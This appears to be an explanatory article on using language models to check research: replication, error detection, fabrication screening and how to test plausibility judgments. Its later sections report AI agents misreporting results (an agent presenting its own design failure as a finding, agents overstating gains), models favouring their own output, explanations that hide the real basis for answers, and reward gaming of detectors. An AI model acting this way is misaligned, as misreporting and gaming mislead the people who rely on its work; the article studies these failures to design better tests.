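Automated checks can cover whole journals. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied a model to 4,452 replication packages (the data and code that accompany articles) from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

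That figure counts flags without separating confirmed errors from false alarms, or a wrong digit in an appendix from a wrong conclusion, so it doesn't measure how much of economics is wrong. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports that human teams reran the analyses in 110 articles from those two fields and could reproduce more than 85% of the claims.

Both figures can be right. The papers that Kohler and colleagues used had an average of 296 table entries. If one entry in 200 is wrong and the errors fall at random, a paper with 296 entries has a 77% chance (1 − 0.995²⁹⁶) of containing at least one error. Most papers could therefore be flagged even if nearly every number in the literature is correct.

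Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much results depend on small parts of the data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. This is alarming if the estimate is the main result. But if an estimate is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.05, it can triple to 0.03 without changing the conclusion.

### Teams working with ChatGPT

Journals will usually want people to do at least part of the checking. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams to test whether AI would help them. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study, find errors in its data or code, and suggest further checks. Human-only teams used no AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams were not allowed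 to read the paper, data or code, and had to rely on ChatGPT's guidance.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could affect the claims being tested. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. There was no sign that the teams using AI raised more false alarms.

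The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is badly out of date. Claude Code now reproduces most results without help. The result for AI-assisted teams may hold up better, because it depends partly on how people behave when they have an assistant. They may stop looking once they have a list of small problems, although the experiment did not test this. Someone should repeat the experiment with current agents before journals assume that a person with AI will catch more than a person alone.

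### Reading a paper for mistakes

Many papers are published without their data, so a checker has only the text. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues built a test called SPOT from 83 papers with 91 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of these errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known one. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had noticed, so the true share of real errors among its reports is probably higher.

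Newer models do far better on similar tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how often models find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. In early 2025, the detection rate was around 30% for papers with a single known error. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The detection rate fell when a paper contained several errors, and the models' confidence was too poorly calibrated to show which papers a person could safely skip.

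*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used ten papers with a total of 100 planted errors. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them for about $0.30 per paper, while a paid reviewing service called Reviewer3 found 30. On different papers with different errors, human reviewers for the *BMJ* found about three of the nine major errors planted in each paper.

Together, the general-purpose models found 91 of the 100 errors, more than any single model did. Four versions of OpenAI's models missed 29, 34, 40 and 44 errors. If their misses had been independent, the number missed by all four would have been about 100 × 0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.44 = 1.7. The actual number was at least nine, so these models miss many of the same errors, and adding another similar model will not help much. Combining the models' results also adds to the false alarms, which a count of planted errors does not include.

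Measuring a model's false alarms requires checking the errors it reports. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this for published AI papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal. One copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong equations and contradictions, and a second removed those it classified as false. According to the paper, the system flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. About 83% of its flags were correct, but it missed around four in ten real errors.

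If those rates hold for the whole sample, about 3.9 of the 4.7 errors flagged per paper are real, and the average paper contains roughly 6.5 errors (3.9/0.6). Most are minor, and only 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 24% of the ICLR papers had an error that might affect how readers interpret the results. The average number of flagged errors in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, possibly because authors have become more careless or just because papers have become longer.

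A long list of correct but minor flags can still waste an editor's time. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) cites an exercise by *The Economist* and Refine, a company that sells AI checks of research. Several models examined 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026, and a human reviewer looked at the serious errors. The models flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

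Researchers can sometimes find an error by comparing a recorded number with a model's prediction. Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using AI to predict boiling points when a prediction didn't match a 75-year-old database. He first suspected his model, but when he checked the original literature, he found that the database was wrong.

### Looking for invented data

There is much less evidence on whether models can detect fabrication. The tests described so far used planted errors, ordinary mistakes or failed replications. A model that finds nearly all planted errors could still miss a well-invented trial, because the manuscript may contain no such errors.

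Software is best at detecting problems in images, because the evidence is visible in the paper itself. In 2023 the biologist Sholto David looked through 715 papers from one toxicology journal and found 63 with inappropriately duplicated images. Imagetwin, an AI program that compares images, found nearly all of these and another 41 he had missed.

Baptiste Scancar and colleagues trained a language model to detect mass-produced papers, using the titles and abstracts of papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products. They reported in *The BMJ* in 2026 that the model was right about 91% of the time in tests and flagged nearly 10% of 2.6 million cancer papers. The model does not analyze a paper's data. A flag means that the title and abstract resemble those of known paper-mill products, so an honest author who follows the same template could be flagged too.

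In the best-known demonstration with patient-level data, a team of eye surgeons used GPT-4 in 2023 to invent a trial of 300 patients in which one type of corneal transplant worked better than another. *Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, who study problematic trials, to examine the spreadsheet. They found that many patients' names did not match their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eyesight before surgery was unrelated to eyesight afterwards. A forger who knew about these checks could ask a newer model to fix all three problems.

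A convincing test of detection would give a model spreadsheets from genuine and invented trials and count how many of each it flagged. Using only retracted trials is a poor substitute, because not all of them are fabricated and the model's training data may include the retraction notices. Until a tool has been tested this way, an editor has no basis for treating its fraud warnings as evidence.

Some tools get even the simple checks wrong. In *Trustworthiness assessment tools must be trustworthy* (trustworthy.scientific.claims, 2026), Ian Hussey, Lukas Jung and Jamie Cummins describe asking at least five developers or teams at a meeting in Montreal how their tools applied the GRIM test for impossible averages to questionnaires with several items, which make many more averages possible. Most had not considered the question, and only one tool dealt with it explicitly, so the others could flag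 correct averages. Hussey and his colleagues maintain their own GRIM software and so have a stake in the issue, but the original GRIM paper explains the same limitation.

### How many flags are right

If fabrication is rare, most of the papers flagged by even a good screen would not be fabricated. Suppose that 2% of papers are fabricated, and that a screen catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 papers, it would flag 16 of the 20 fabricated ones and 49 of the other 980. Only about one in four of the 65 flagged papers would be fabricated.

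| Share of papers fabricated | Fabricated papers caught, per 1,000 | Honest papers flagged, per 1,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 25% | 200 | 38 | 84% |

The last row resembles the situation Carlisle described at *Anaesthesia*, where he judged 26% of the trials with spreadsheets to be "zombies". The same screen would be far more reliable there than in a field with little fabrication.

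In the first row, the screen is still useful. An editor can ask for data from 65 teams instead of 1,000, and only four of the 935 unflagged papers are fabricated. Three out of four flagged teams have done nothing wrong. A routine request for a spreadsheet does them little harm, but they are harmed a great deal if the journal treats the flag as an accusation.

If 2% of papers are fabricated, the screen would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of honest papers for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. Adding a second check is probably easier. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, both would flag about 13 of the 20 fabricated papers and two or three honest ones, so 84% of the papers flagged twice would be fabricated. However, the other seven fabricated papers would be missed. A second model would be a poor choice for the second check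 because it would probably share many of the first one's mistakes. Inspecting the spreadsheet would be better because it uses new evidence.

### Combining models, programs and people

A model is useful for work that requires reading, such as finding the sample size, the number of questionnaire items and the averages in a paper. An ordinary program should then do the arithmetic, because it produces the same result every time. If the program flags an average, a person can check the extracted numbers against the paper in a minute or two.

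When a journal has data and code, an agent can rerun the analysis without seeing the published results. A program can then compare the two sets of numbers, as in the study by Kohler and colleagues. If they differ, the error can be corrected to see whether the conclusion changes. An editor who starts with errors that change a conclusion, and leaves typing mistakes to the authors, has far fewer errors to handle.

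For mistakes in the text, the model should quote the passage or equation and explain what is wrong. A second model can try to refute each point before a person sees it. The economist Alexis Akira Toda, quoted in *The Economist*'s article, found that AI makes it easier to check a possible flaw in a theory paper but does not reliably replace the judgment needed to find one. Reviewers should therefore read the paper and write down their own concerns before opening the model's list. This might also prevent the loss of attention that Brodeur and colleagues may have observed, though nobody has shown this.

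Suspected fabrication needs a different route. The editor should ask for the spreadsheet and have someone examine it without knowing what the model flagged.

A journal should also record how many flags turn out to be right. It needs to inspect a random sample of unflagged papers to learn what the system misses. If an editor thoroughly inspects 100 of these papers and finds no serious problems, as many as 3% of all unflagged papers could still have them, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain none about 5% of the time.

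## Testing whether a model has learned to judge plausibility

A model can score well at predicting the results of past replications without being able to judge a new claim. Its training data may have included those results, or it may favour claims from famous universities or rate every surprising claim as implausible. A good test rules out these explanations one at a time. Its organisers should also settle the claims, the prompt and the scoring rule before they run it.

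### Use outcomes the model can't have seen

If a model is given the abstract of Bem's precognition paper and predicts that a replication will fail, it may only be repeating what many articles have said about the paper. The presence of a test's answers in a model's training data is called contamination.

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it knows, but this works badly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions about world events and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events happened before any model's training data ended, and the rest happened after every model's had ended. The models were much more accurate on the older events, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

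The older questions might have been easier, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On events neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

Knowledge that affects an answer indirectly is especially hard to suppress. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of asking a model, told to answer as if it were 2018, when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them. Three models adjusted their answers to only 19.2% of such questions, compared with 82.5% when the question asked directly about a later fact. Two reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions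 (48% to 72%), but Li and colleagues found that reasoning models' forecasts benefited more from leaked knowledge than those of other models. A model told to judge an old priming study as if it were 2010 might avoid mentioning the failed replication but still be influenced by the poor reputation the field has since acquired.

Asking the model whether it recalls the paper is more useful, but only a "yes" is informative. Searching the training data for the paper's text can also miss a leak. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched an open model's training data for reworded versions of test questions. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of those they found. Similarly, a blog post or review article can reveal that a study failed to replicate without quoting the study.

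Statistical tests for contamination need far more claims than replication projects have. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting contamination is roughly

m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

where α is the share of items the model has seen. The other term, e, is how much the detector's average score differs between seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If e is 0.5 and the model has seen a tenth of the claims, the test needs about 2,500 claims. With 41 claims, it would reliably detect contamination only if the model had seen about 78% of them. The formula proved unreliable for small samples, so these figures are rough. But finding "no evidence of contamination" in a few dozen claims means very little.

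The two dependable ways to test a model on results that weren't in its training data are to use outcomes that nobody has published or results that came out after that data ended. Unpublished outcomes work for any model, but someone has to pay for the replications and keep the results secret, and each set loses its value once it is public. Recent results cost much less, but the newer the model, the fewer of them can be used.

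Vivalt used recent results and screened them in three steps:

1. Keep only papers whose results first appeared after the model's reported cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, that was 30 April 2026.
2. Search for earlier disclosures in companion papers, talks, abstracts, CVs and the news. One experiment's findings had appeared in a seminar abstract under a different title. A single disclosed finding was enough to exclude the whole paper.
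3. Ask the models to report any result they recall. They recalled none from the 39 papers that remained, but did recall some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded.

Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best. The models still beat a simple benchmark on the rest, so a few leaked papers can't explain their accuracy.

Answers can also leak through the prompt, which *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from leakage through training data. Some of Vivalt's study plans contained results from pilot studies, but excluding the affected papers raised Astra's mean squared error only from 0.021 to 0.023. In a replication test, organisers should remove later corrections and comments from the paper before the model reads it.

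### Change one thing at a time

Even when the outcomes are clean, a model may be relying on a shortcut. Organisers can test for this by giving it two versions of a paper that differ in one respect.

| Change to the paper | What the score should do | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a famous university for an obscure one | Stay about the same | Judging by prestige |
| Swap the journal | Stay about the same | Judging by prestige |
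| Reword without changing the meaning | Stay about the same | Judging by style |
| Increase the sample and recalculate the statistics | Rise | Ignoring precision |
| Make the effect too large for the treatment | Fall | Ignoring plausibility |

Prestige may carry some information about replication, but a journal still needs to know how much of a score comes from the author's address.

Researchers have built tests like these for AI peer reviewers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes 18 experiments. Some assigned the authors to highly ranked universities or to fictitious small ones, and others planted contradictions, such as a number in the abstract that conflicted with the results. *Prestige over merit* (2025) also varied the race, ethnicity and gender suggested by the authors' names, and included a version that hid their identities.

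A score can change after any edit, so the test needs harmless edits for comparison. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used both harmless edits and edits meant to damage a paper's reasoning. People who checked the damaging edits judged that 90.2% of them made the paper less sound, so a perfect reviewer would appear to miss about one in ten.

The most useful pair tests whether the model compares the effect with what the treatment could plausibly do. The easiest way to design this pair is to change the treatment and keep every number the same. Changing the standardised effect instead would also mean changing the sample size or the p-value, because those two together determine the effect in a simple two-group trial.

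Suppose two invented abstracts each describe a trial with 83 pupils per group, in which the treated pupils' exam marks were 0.40 standard deviations higher (p = 0.01). The abstracts differ only in the treatment, which is a ten-minute writing exercise in one and a year of individual tutoring in the other. An effect of 0.40 is believable for intensive tutoring but far too large for a short writing exercise. For each abstract, the model estimates the probability that a new trial with 10,000 pupils would find at least half the reported effect. If the model uses only the statistics, its two estimates will be the same.

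However, a model that has merely learned to distrust short psychological exercises would also pass. So the organisers add a second pair with an effect of 0.05 and about 5,300 pupils per group, which keeps the p-value at 0.01. A model with good judgment might answer like this:

| Treatment | Effect of 0.40, 83 per group | Effect of 0.05, 5,300 per group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute exercise | 20% | 70% | +50 points |
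| Year of tutoring | 65% | 80% | +15 points |

If the model's scores depended only on sample size, both rows would rise by about the same amount, and if they depended only on the topic, neither would change. The extra 35 points for the exercise suggest that the model is comparing the effect with the treatment. One set of four abstracts proves little, so the organisers should write dozens on different subjects and have experts say beforehand which way each score should move.

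Altered papers can test only whether a model's judgment moves in the right direction, because nobody can say whether 20% is the right probability for an invented trial. Testing calibration requires real outcomes. When organisers alter a real paper, they must also carry the change through every table. Otherwise the model may lower its score because the paper contradicts itself rather than because the effect is implausible.

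### Include true findings that sound false

A model that doubts every surprising claim would score well on a test made of findings from leading psychology journals, because many surprising claims there failed to replicate. The test therefore needs surprising claims that are true. Textbook cases such as the bacterial cause of ulcers won't work, because their outcomes are already in the model's training data.

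Organisers can ask experts which recent claims are most surprising, then try to replicate all of them. Suppose they try to replicate 80 claims and succeed with 20. A model that rejects every claim is right on 75% of them. But it gets all the false claims right and all the true ones wrong, so its average accuracy across the two groups is only 50%, the same as guessing. Organisers should report that average, or the AUC within the surprising claims, alongside overall accuracy.

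Surprising findings already known to be true would be easier to use, but they might differ from the false ones in some obvious way, such as having larger samples. The model could then use that difference to tell them apart instead of judging plausibility.

### Compare the model with cheaper forecasts

The least demanding baseline is to give every claim the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 prediction market questions, without letting them search for information. On the more recent questions, always giving the overall share of "yes" outcomes had a Brier score of 0.216 (lower is better). The weakest model scored 0.234, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5 but worse than the base rate. Four Claude models beat the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033.

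That base rate came from the outcomes of the test questions, which a forecaster wouldn't know. A fairer baseline would use the replication rate from earlier projects, even if that rate turns out to be wrong for the new claims.

The second baseline is a formula that uses only the original p-value, since such formulas have predicted replication about as well as prediction markets. A third uses the past replication rate in each claim's field as the claim's probability of replicating. If a language model can't beat these baselines, there is little reason to use one.

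An expert panel should judge the same claims as the model, from the same material. Experts may also have heard the results of some replications at conferences, so the organisers should ask them and drop those claims for both the panel and the model. They should compare the model with the panel's average forecast as well as with individual members, because averaging makes the panel harder to beat.

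### Test enough claims

Suppose a model is right on 63% of 41 claims. The standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 41) = 0.075, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 78%. The model could be no better than a coin toss or more accurate than prediction markets, which were right on 73% of the 103 pooled claims.

The number of claims needed to tell 65% accuracy from 75% depends on the comparison. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

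| Comparison | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| One model against a fixed benchmark of 65% | About 170 |
| Two forecasters on the same claims, with only one of them right on 20% of claims | About 155 |
| Two forecasters on the same claims, with only one of them right on 30% of claims | About 235 |
| Two forecasters on different claims | About 330 each |

Testing both forecasters on the same claims is therefore much more efficient, especially if they usually agree. Even so, 155 claims is more than half of the 274 that SCORE replicated, so most tests can detect only large differences.

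Running the model ten times on 41 claims still gives only 41 outcomes to test it against. Several claims from one paper also provide less evidence than the same number from different papers, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

Testing many models or prompts and reporting only the best score can also overstate accuracy. If 20 models each had a true accuracy of 60% and made independent mistakes, the best of them would score about 74% on 41 claims by luck. Developers should use one set of claims to choose the model and prompt, and another to measure accuracy.

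### Move to a new field

A model can also learn patterns specific to one collection of claims. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on reworded copies of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not seen. It did not improve on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weak because its score there was close to chance.

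Splitting claims at random into a training set and a test set would not show whether a model can judge claims from fields or replication projects it hasn't seen. Organisers should instead keep whole fields and whole replication projects out of training. In the Predicting Replicability Challenge, fewer teams beat a Brier score of 0.25 when the claims came from a new project, which suggests that this precaution matters.

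When evaluators test a model on a new field, they should report how well it ranks claims by plausibility separately from how well its probabilities are calibrated. If the model ranks the claims well but is too optimistic about them overall, the optimism is easy to correct. If it can't rank them, it has not learned anything useful about that field.

### Test on papers written by AI

AI-written papers may contain different mistakes from those in the training data. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models for Epoch AI, a research group. Astra set too tight a limit on the length of the models' output, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The arithmetic in such a paper could be perfect, so to catch the mistake a reader would have to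 notice that the experiment's design had produced the result.

AI agents may also overstate what they have achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. They reached at most 15% of its gains, and the article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise". Projects like this could supply good test cases, because someone can rerun the code and compare the real gain with the reported one.

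A model that judges AI-written papers may also favour its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. The models may be biased towards their own output, or they may simply be poor at recognising good research.

Organisers can separate a model's preference for its own writing from a difference in writing quality by having models A and B each write up the same studies and then judge all the papers. Suppose A gives its own papers an average of 70 and B's papers 62, while B gives A's papers 66 and its own 64. Both prefer A's papers, perhaps because A writes better, but A prefers them by eight points and B by only two. The six-point difference is the sum of the two models' preferences for their own writing. Half of the studies should contain a planted flaw, to show whether this preference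 leads a model to miss errors in its own papers.

### Let someone try to beat the detector

A detector may work well until authors can use it themselves. Suppose a fabricated paper has a 20% chance of passing the detector. If its author asks a language model for ten versions, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real versions would share many features, which would lower this figure, but an author who sees the score after each attempt can use it to improve the next one.

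The test should therefore include a second model that tries to raise the detector's plausibility score. Organisers give this model some papers whose claims failed to replicate, show it the detector's score, and let it revise the text for a fixed number of rounds without changing the methods, data or results. Because the evidence stays the same, the score should hardly rise. If it rises a lot, the detector is responding to the writing rather than the evidence.

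Using the detector's score as a reward for training an AI scientist would create the same problem on a larger scale, because the AI might learn to write convincing papers instead of doing sound research. One safeguard is to keep a second detector that no author or training process can query, and to replicate a random sample of high-scoring papers.

Judging plausibility doesn't catch an author who invents a believable result, so a journal would still have to inspect the data.

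### Change the inputs to check the stated reasons

A model's explanation for a plausibility score may look like an expert's even if something else determined the score. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Li and colleagues found something similar in forecasting. When they told reasoning models to ignore later events, 98.8% of the written reasoning did not mention any. But the gap in Brier score between old and new questions was larger for these models (0.097) than for the others (0.067), so reading the explanations would not have exposed the leak of later information.

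Altering the paper provides a better check. Suppose a model gives a claim a 25% chance of replicating and cites the small sample of 40 people. The organisers change the sample to 400, keep the effect the same and recalculate the p-value. If the score stays at 25%, the small sample probably wasn't the main reason for it. But a second, equally strong reason could have kept the score low, so the organisers should also try removing both.

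They should then change something the explanation did not mention, such as the university. If the score rises from 25% to 40%, the explanation left out something that affected the score. Scores vary between runs, so the test needs several runs of each version and many papers.

The reason a model gives for its score can be useful even if it had no effect on the score. For example, if the model writes that the control group did a different task, an editor can check this in the paper.
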